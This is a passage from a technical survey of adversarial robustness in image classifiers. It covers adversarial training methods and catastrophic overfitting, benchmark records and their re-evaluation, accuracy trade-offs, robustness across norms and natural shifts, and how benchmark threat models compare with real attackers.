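The networks differ in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each method. Clean accuracy falls slightly with TRADES and early stopping, then rises by more than 8 points as the training data grows.

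### Cheaper training and catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack steps. "Free" adversarial training, from 2019, avoids most of that computation by using one backward pass to update both the weights and the altered image. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, so the attack still gets several steps. "Fast" training, from 2020, goes back to a single FGSM step but starts it from a random point.

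The free and fast training methods both lose some robustness. On CIFAR-10, the free method scores 41.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the 2018 network, which has the same architecture. The fast method scores 43.21% with a much smaller network. On ImageNet, both methods trail a more thorough recipe by a wider margin. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit with its own benchmark, reports that its recipe for a 50-layer network beat free training by 6.32 points of robust accuracy and FGSM training by 8.66. The recipe was also more accurate than they were on unmodified images, by 5.14 and 9.48 points respectively.

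Single-step training has a worse problem, called catastrophic overfitting. At some point the network stops being robust to multi-step attacks altogether, although it still resists the single step it trains on. This is what happened to the FGSM-trained networks in the 2018 experiments. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a wide CIFAR-10 network at several budgets:

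| Single-step training | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Unmodified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.58% | 0.00% | 84.89% |
| FGSM with random start | 54.85% | 35.77% | 80.14% |
| FGSM with heavier noise | 59.81% | 41.65% | 74.73% |

Plain FGSM training does best of the three at 4/255 but fails completely at 8/255. The failure can't be detected from accuracy on unmodified images, because the FGSM-trained network has higher accuracy on them than the two robust networks do.

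A random start makes it harder for the network to overfit to FGSM's narrow set of changes, but the random-start version also fell to 0% at a larger budget, where the version with heavier noise kept 22.50%. In the CIFAR-100 results of *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the heavier-noise version came within about a point of PGD training at 8/255, but at 32/255 it dropped to 0% while PGD training kept 4.13%.

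Anyone who trains this way should run multi-step PGD on validation images throughout training, because the collapse doesn't show up in the training loss. Taking fewer PGD steps is a more cautious way to save computation. The large ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD.

### The highest scores and how they hold up

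Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench. The highest AutoAttack scores under the ℓ∞ norm were:

| Images | Budget | Unmodified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All three networks use MeanSparse, an operation added to a robust network after training. It removes small variations in the network's activations around their mean. This also removes some of the gradient, which is an obvious reason to test it with BPDA, an attack that replaces such a step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

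RobustBench lists the results of that test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, it falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without MeanSparse. A third network's accuracy rose from 71.07% to 72.08% when its designers added MeanSparse, but fell to 68.94% under BPDA, so the apparent gain became a small loss in all three cases.

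The best scores that have held up are therefore 73.71% on CIFAR-10, from Bartoldson and colleagues, and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, from Wang and colleagues. The 62.12% on ImageNet was measured with AutoAttack on a network with the same added operation, and it is probably a few points too high.

Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports a much higher ImageNet score that does not appear in VanillaBench. A very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images, beat the previous ℓ∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points, raising it from just under 60% to about 71%. Nearly all the ImageNet networks in VanillaBench used no additional data, so this result suggests that additional data matters as much on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

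Newer work has not clearly raised the CIFAR records. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the networks of Bartoldson and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues in first place. Its own tests ran three of AutoAttack's attacks on a quarter of the test images and gave scores about half a point above the leaderboard's. The 2026 oscillator network had a higher reported CIFAR-10 score, but a transfer attack brought it below the record.

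In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) found a second use for the diffusion model that generates images. They train the classifier so that its internal features on an attacked image resemble those the diffusion model computes from a noisy copy of the original. They report consistent gains in clean accuracy and in robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They present the method as an improvement to the 2023 recipe and test it mostly on networks smaller than the record holders.

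### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without giving the score of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel filled this gap for 184 of the 186 networks, using published model collections and the papers that introduced each architecture. He found a figure for the same architecture in 90 cases and used a related architecture with a known score as a proxy in the other 94. For example, a 40-layer wide network is the proxy for the 70-layer one that many robust classifiers use.

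| Images and budget | Matched networks | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points looks inflated, because a CIFAR-10 score seems to have ended up in the comparison. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 network, which scores 75.13% on unmodified images, 20.21 points below its proxy, so the proxy must score 95.34%. He gives exactly that score for the same proxy on CIFAR-10, and it is far above the median of 80.75% for the matched CIFAR-100 networks. The figure of 13.96 points from exact matches is more reliable, though it is based on only ten networks.

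Other features of the comparison could make the loss of accuracy look too small. The ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, although better ones exist, while many of the robust networks used newer methods. A fairer test trains the same network with ordinary and with adversarial training. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three ImageNet transformers, which reached 80.36% to 82.65% accuracy with ordinary training, and reports a loss of about 10 points from adversarial training.

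ImageNet users thus pay somewhere around 8 to 10 points.

These averages also include many old networks, and newer ones are more accurate. The mean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on unmodified images rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. A gap remains on CIFAR-10, where the ten most robust networks average 93.65% on unmodified images and the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. When nobody is attacking, the robust networks therefore make about thirteen times as many errors on average as the best ordinary classifier.

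### Do accuracy and robustness have to conflict?

Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unmodified inputs, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always change the answer. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. The example is rather artificial because the attacker's budget is too large for the task, allowing the attacker to move an input to where the other label is correct.

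Tsipras and colleagues made a stronger argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), using an example where more training data can't remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Each label is +1 or −1, and one input feature matches it 90% of the time. Another 900 features each average only 0.1 in the label's direction, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the average of those 900 features gives the right label 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 reduces that to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 can't change that feature's sign. Any classifier that does much better than 90% without an attack has to rely on the weak features, which the attacker can reverse.

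Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs contain weak features of this kind. They altered training images until a network misclassified each one, relabelled the images with those wrong classes, and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still did far better than chance on ordinary test images, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such information, which would explain some of the lost accuracy.

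Since 2018, the best CIFAR-10 networks have gained about 30 points of robust accuracy and 6.5 points of clean accuracy, so the tradeoff between the two is not fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes one way to use extra data to improve both. An ordinary network labels additional images, and the robust network learns to reproduce those labels on both the unmodified and the attacked versions.

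Blending the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, as MixedNUTS (2024) does, can also recover accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS correctly labels 83.08% of unmodified images and 41.80% under the strongest attack on record. The most robust single network scores 75.22% and 42.66%, so MixedNUTS gains nearly 8 points on unmodified images and loses less than 1 point under attack.

Much of the measured loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from limited data and current training methods. It is still unclear whether all of it does, since none of the 186 networks in VanillaBench is as accurate as the best ordinary classifier on the same kind of images.

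### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how much more robustness extra computation could buy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss on test images with a formula of this form:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains. In a fuller version of the formula, B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

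With good images, the best use of extra computation was to increase the network and the data at about the same rate. The earlier record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data and reached 70.69%. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, which the team also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the little over 10²¹ that the record network needed. That many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024.

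An extrapolation this long depends heavily on the chosen formula. The team also fitted a simpler curve without the constant term E. At 10²⁵ operations, this curve predicts a loss of 0.50, already below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 from the other two fits for the same generator. The ceiling is therefore partly a result of including a constant. The slow progress at realistic amounts of compute is better supported, because it appears in the networks the team trained.

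To see whether a ceiling near 90% made sense, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The team counted an image as still showing its original class if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images failed this test. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced something that looked like a different animal or vehicle. The rest were too unclear to label.

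Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, but the agreement may be partly luck. All three raters belonged to the team, and they mislabelled more than one in ten of the same images before the attack, so the altered pixels did not cause all of their errors.

The study gives good reason to think that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images when the network is robust, because changes that fool such a network have to look more like a real change of class. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. That leaves a gap of 17 points, although AutoAttack searched only for changes that would fool the network, not people.

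## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Each record in the previous section applies to one norm and one budget, but attacks and natural changes such as fog can fall outside both. Robustness to one kind of change carries over to others to some extent, but often much less than a high score suggests. Training against one kind can even make a classifier weaker against another.

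### The 2018 MNIST network outside its training budget

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and attacked it at other budgets. Its accuracy below 0.3 was the same as at 0.3 or better, and it dropped sharply just above 0.3. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the released network with a wide range of methods. The network kept 88% accuracy at 0.3, but a budget of 0.34 was enough to fool it on half the images.

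The thresholds in the network's first layer explain this sudden drop. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) examined the network's weights in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and found thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 and darken a white one only to 0.7, so neither crosses a threshold. With a budget of 0.34, both can. Madry and colleagues reported a drop like this only for MNIST.

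An attacker working in another norm can cross the thresholds with a smaller total change. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 size of 8.4. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 rules that out, but it lets the attacker brighten nine black pixels to 0.5, well above the lower threshold. Schott and colleagues compared several MNIST networks under three different limits:

| Network | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ2 1.5 | 12 changed pixels |
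|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, pixels rounded to black or white | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry et al. | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, pixels rounded | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The 2018 network does best in the first column and worst in the last. Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool it, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

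Schott and colleagues designed analysis by synthesis, which trains a separate image generator for each digit and picks the digit whose generator best reproduces the input. They concede that its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, which may give it an unfair advantage, so its high scores are less certain than the other models' low scores.

Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, kept quite good accuracy at ℓ2 budgets up to 4.5. They tested it with PGD, which follows gradients, but the network's thresholding filters mask gradients from an ℓ2 attacker. A black pixel has to pass 0.3 before it activates these filters, so the gradient at 0 gives almost no information about which pixels to change. Tramèr and Boneh trained the same architecture, also against ℓ∞ perturbations, and attacked it at an ℓ2 budget of 2. Accuracy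 was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label.

Gradient masking doesn't affect PGD in the ℓ∞ norm at a perturbation size of 0.3, where few pixels can cross a threshold anyway. A tester who has ruled it out in one norm therefore still has to check for it in the others.

### Why one norm need not cover another

The example Tsipras and colleagues used to show that accuracy can conflict with robustness can also show that robustness under one norm can conflict with robustness under another. In it, a small ℓ∞ change reverses the 900 weak features but can't change the sign of the strong one.

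Now suppose the budget is in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. Spreading this budget over the 900 weak features moves each by only about 0.002, and a classifier that adds them up is still right 99.8% of the time. So a classifier is safer relying on the strong feature against the ℓ∞ attacker and on the weak features against the ℓ1 attacker.

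Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. When the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of an input from class A, the strong feature still indicates A but the weak features indicate B. When the ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature of an input from class B, the result is the same. The two altered inputs are statistically identical, so any label that is right for one is wrong for the other. Average accuracy over the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving every input the same label.

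A similar theorem covers small rotations and shifts of the image. Moving the image by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 positions, where it is hard to tell from the weak features around it. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions depends on the weak features, so an ℓ∞ attacker can fool it.

Real photographs are more complicated than this example, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that it makes adversarial examples inevitable in practice. On CIFAR-10, they found a partial conflict. They trained the wide 2018 architecture against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, and it was 71.0% accurate under that attack but 16.4% accurate under an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2000/255. When they trained the same architecture against the ℓ1 attack, it was 66.2% accurate under ℓ1 and 53.4% accurate under ℓ∞. An ordinary network scored zero on both, so some robustness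 carried over, but much more from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

### Training against several kinds of change

One remedy is to train on all the attacks of interest. Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each training image, then trained either on all the results or only on the one with the highest loss. They measured the following accuracies on 1,000 MNIST test images, with budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever norm works on each image.

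| Trained on | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three, every result | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 49.9% |
| All three, highest loss | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows show how an average can mislead. Someone who switched from ℓ∞ training to ℓ2 training would see average robustness rise from 38.2% to 46.7%:

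(91.1 + 12.1 + 11.3)/3 = 38.2
(0.4 + 68.0 + 71.8)/3 = 46.7

But accuracy against an attacker who can choose the norm would fall from 6.8% to 0.4%, because the ℓ2-trained network has almost no defence against ℓ∞ changes. The average is a fair summary if the different changes occur at random. Tramèr and Boneh consider the last column more appropriate for security, since an attacker will pick whichever change works.

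Training on all three attacks helps a great deal, but the resulting network still does worse than separate networks trained on one attack each. If one network could match each separate network in that network's own norm, its accuracy in the last column could be as high as 71.8%, but the best result was 52.4%. Part of the gap comes from gradient masking, since the networks trained on all three attacks also learned to use thresholds. On CIFAR-10, training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks gave 61.1%, compared with a possible 66.2%.

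Training against several attacks also takes more computation, roughly in proportion to the number of attacks. The CIFAR-10 recipe used 10 steps for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ1, which means about 31 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, compared with 11 for ℓ∞ alone. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces the computation with stochastic adversarial training. This method rests on the conjecture that training has to cover all the kinds of change but doesn't have to use them all at once.

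A network that resists each attack separately may still fail when someone combines them. Tramèr and Boneh split the budget between a rotation or shift and an ℓ∞ change, for example half of each. This lowered the accuracy of a network trained on both kinds of change from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

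### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) made this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *MultiRobustBench*, testing 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths each). Three types limit the size of the change by its ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The others shift colours, move pixels slightly, stretch the image elastically, alter it through its JPEG encoding (in two versions), or limit the change by LPIPS, a distance that tracks human perception better than a norm does.

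Strong attacks lower everyone's accuracy, so Dai and colleagues don't compare accuracies directly. They divide the network's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a small network trained on exactly that attack:

score = 100 × (accuracy of the network) / (accuracy of the specialist)

If a network has 30% accuracy on an attack where the specialist has 60%, it scores 50. One leaderboard ranks networks by their average score over the 180 attacks, and another ranks them by their lowest score.

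The best average score was 67.76 and the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since no specialist can be more than 100% accurate, a score of 3.30 means that the network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time under any attack, so it would have a higher worst-case score.

The worst-case scores mean that every network had a weakness that an attacker free to choose any of the 180 attacks could exploit. They don't mean that the networks are useless under most attacks, since each score comes from a single attack. None of the networks had trained on all the attack types in the test, and those at the top of the two leaderboards had trained on between 0.55% and 11.6% of the 180 attacks.

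Different networks lead the average and worst-case leaderboards. The network with the highest average score was trained with extra data and the method from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, which trains on all three norms. It classified 88.87% of unmodified images correctly. The two networks with the best worst-case scores were trained on LPIPS attacks and classified only about 72% of unmodified images correctly. Elastic stretching and small pixel movements were the hardest attacks to resist. The best average score on elastic attacks alone was 38.48.

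Some methods that raise robustness in a single norm did not help here. When Dai and colleagues trained networks of four sizes on LPIPS attacks, the two smaller ones generally scored higher than the two larger ones, which they attribute to larger networks overfitting to the attacks they train on. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case, as in the MNIST example. Elastic attacks alone caused the decline.

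### Attacks that appear after training

The elastic and JPEG attacks in MultiRobustBench come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which first appeared in 2019. A later version, by Kaufmann and colleagues, introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests ImageNet classifiers against eighteen new non-ℓp attacks that the defences have not trained on. Kaufmann and colleagues found that existing robustness measures did not capture how well a network resists unforeseen attacks, and that other training strategies could do better than the standard ones.

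A defender can also train the network on each new attack after it appears, but doing this naively tends to undo some of the earlier training. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap in a network's robustness between two attacks has an upper limit that depends on how far each attack shifts the network's output scores. The method therefore penalizes those shifts, both in the first round of training and each time it adds an attack. This improved robust accuracy on three image datasets, with little extra training time. The network is still vulnerable to a new attack until the next round of training.

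### Corruption and natural shift

Bad weather and poor cameras can change an image far more than the usual budgets allow, even though these changes aren't chosen to fool the classifier. Darkening a picture by 10% lowers a pixel value of 200 by 20, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 8. A proof of robustness or a perfect test result at 8/255 would therefore not cover the darker picture.

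The standard test for robustness to common image corruptions is ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), which applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), found that adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur, which affect fine detail, but reduced it under fog and changes in contrast, which affect the image more broadly. Tramèr and Boneh note that no single classifier does best on all common corruptions, which is similar to their own results.

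Natural shift is harder to study because nobody applies it with a formula. The photographs simply come from another place, time or collection. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

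effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy expected from the model's score on the original test set

Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on the original test set typically score 63% on a new set of photographs. A model that scores 75% on the original set and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that scores 80% and 67% may have none, because its higher score on the new set could simply reflect its higher overall accuracy.

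Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. They examined techniques including adversarial training, and most gave no effective robustness to natural shift. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which helped only in some cases. A high score on RobustBench or ImageNet-C is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will be accurate on photographs from a new source.

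### Category boundaries that differ from people's

Adversarial training controls how a classifier behaves close to its training images, but it doesn't directly guide where the boundaries between categories should lie further away. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the 2018 MNIST network classified it as a particular digit with at least 90% confidence. The resulting images were unrecognisable to people.

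Such images prove that the network is overconfident, but they are a poor test of where it draws the line between two categories, since a person would say they show neither. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports an experiment with images that look more like objects. The researchers took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and searched for images on which a pair of them confidently disagreed. For example, one might confidently classify an image as a lion while the other confidently classifies it as a race car.

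An evolutionary algorithm searched the images that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, can produce. It adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator, keeping the settings that made both classifiers in a pair more confident in their conflicting answers. The algorithm needed no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't interfere. The search produced three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs, or 1,008 images in total.

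Sixty people recruited online then chose between the two categories for 168 images each and said how confident they were. Ten people judged each image. The majority choice of the other nine predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers, each tested on the images made to target it, predicted an individual's answer 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or where people said they were certain.

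The design guarantees part of this result. On each image the two targeted classifiers give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with any given person, and average agreement across the four classifiers has to be about 50%. But a classifier with human-like boundaries would have stood out. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier's agreement was 85.5% to 87.9%, well above that of any classifier in the actual experiment.

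The better evidence for a general mismatch comes from 17 other robust classifiers on RobustBench, which were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A classifier's agreement with people was not significantly related to its accuracy under PGD. But two robust classifiers already disagreed on these images, so the 14-point gap may be larger than it would be on ordinary photographs.

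All 21 classifiers were trained against the same kind of threat, ℓ∞ changes to ImageNet images, and the researchers caution that their results may not hold for other definitions of robustness. The existing networks they used differed in design, data and training, so they don't attribute differences in human agreement to any one of these. They also had only one trained copy of each network, and another copy might have behaved differently.

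The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show that adversarial training makes boundaries less human. Earlier work suggests the opposite. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to make images on which an ordinary and a robust classifier disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A classifier can also be too stable. Because of its thresholds, the 2018 MNIST network barely responds to anything fainter than 0.3 on a black background. Suppose someone adds the missing strokes of an 8 to a 3 in dark grey (brightness 0.3). A person may well read an 8, but the added strokes never cross the threshold, so the network would probably still answer 3. A standard stress test would count that answer as a success, because the change is within the budget and the recorded label is still 3.

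Researchers use the term excessive invariance for cases where a network gives the same answer even though a change to the image has altered its correct class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) caused this error with small changes that altered the class human labellers assigned. They did so for adversarially trained networks and for networks with a mathematical proof of robustness. The networks with a proof could not avoid the error, because the proof guaranteed that their answer would stay the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made this error more common.

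Choosing a smaller budget helps, but no single budget suits every image. A change of 0.3 may be harmless to a thick, clear 3 but change which digit an untidy one looks like. The same problem arises on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255, where Bartoldson and colleagues found about 280 attacked images that misled most of their human raters in the same way as the network. A classifier that kept the original label on all 280 would gain 2.8 points of robust accuracy on the full test set, but it would disagree with most of the raters about those images.

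## Do benchmark scores predict how a deployed system fares against real attackers?

A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a deployed system will withstand real attackers, because the benchmark's attacker has little in common with documented ones. On RobustBench, the attacker has the model's weights and many attempts, but must start from a given test image and can change its pixels only within a fixed limit. Documented attackers seldom have the weights and often get few attempts, but they can usually change the input as much as they like.

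### Threat models with a real attacker behind them

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real products and services that someone would want to attack, and asked what the attacker could submit in each case. They distinguish five possibilities:

- an invisible change to an input that the attacker didn't choose;
- any change that keeps the content, such as cropping a pirated boxing match that people still want to watch;
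- any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguise that has to get past security guards as well as a face-recognition camera;
- any input with the required content, such as a spam message that still advertises something;
- any input at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found no convincing example of an attacker who needs the change to an input to be invisible. Subtlety often helps, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can usually make a visible one instead.

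Research on small input changes often uses the example of a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

Some visible changes to the image also caused the 2018 MNIST network to misclassify digits. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts, and changing only the background reduced accuracy to zero. A person could still read the digits in both cases, but the changes were far larger than the perturbations allowed in the network's training.

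An attacker can keep submitting unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier. The best robust CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.3% of unmodified images, so this attacker needs about 16 attempts on average. The best ordinary classifier mislabels 0.5%, which raises the average to 200.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, gives a different view in a section of his own. He argues that the overall number of errors isn't all that matters for security, because an attacker also cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He would choose a classifier by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Suppose that a share p of inputs come from the benchmark's attacker, who always beats the ordinary classifier. The robust CIFAR-10 network then makes fewer errors overall if

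p × 73.71 > (1 − p) × (99.5 − 93.68),

or when p is above about 7%. A traffic-sign reader almost certainly faces far fewer attacks than that. But the sum counts all errors equally, and a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### What documented attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, Apruzzese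 and colleagues found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

The model is also only one part of the system an attacker faces. Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The upper layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning helps most. The filter's response takes time and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught the message, or even that a model was involved.

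Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, or inputs the attacker submits to the model. A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector shows why this can mislead. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an attack algorithm. A real attacker might well prefer the faster method. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

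The situation is similar in network security, where classifiers look for intruders in traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still describes gradient attacks as impractical there, because outsiders can't access the detector's weights or query it. It considers simple changes made without feedback the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says earlier assessments overlooked how deployed models change over time, which can make an attack outdated.

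### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems at work what outsiders can access. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders can access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. 34.6% reported that outsiders can access the inputs, with or without access to the model.

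They also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the number that published black-box attacks need:

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% of participants didn't answer. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and about 29% of the systems allow at least 100. At most 24% would allow the 5,000 queries per image that Square Attack can use. Many of those have no limit, although their owners could easily add one.

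These are participants' own accounts of their systems and cover only the routes they knew about, so the true level of access could be higher.

### Why test with full access anyway?

A model's weights can leak, and the company can't take them back. Attackers may also become more skilled while a system is in use. Athalye and colleagues argue for this reason that a defence has to withstand both existing and future attacks. A white-box test comes closer to measuring this than a test that copies today's attackers.

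The 2023 survey gives this argument some support. In it, 48.1% of participants said they took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. If an attacker can guess which public model a company started from, that model may be a good substitute on which to build a transfer attack, even if the deployed model's weights are secret.

Gradients may also matter less than the objection implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose promising changes to a file, then tries many of them. It assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy but choose the changes at random. If so, gradients save the attacker work, but the detector is vulnerable even without them.

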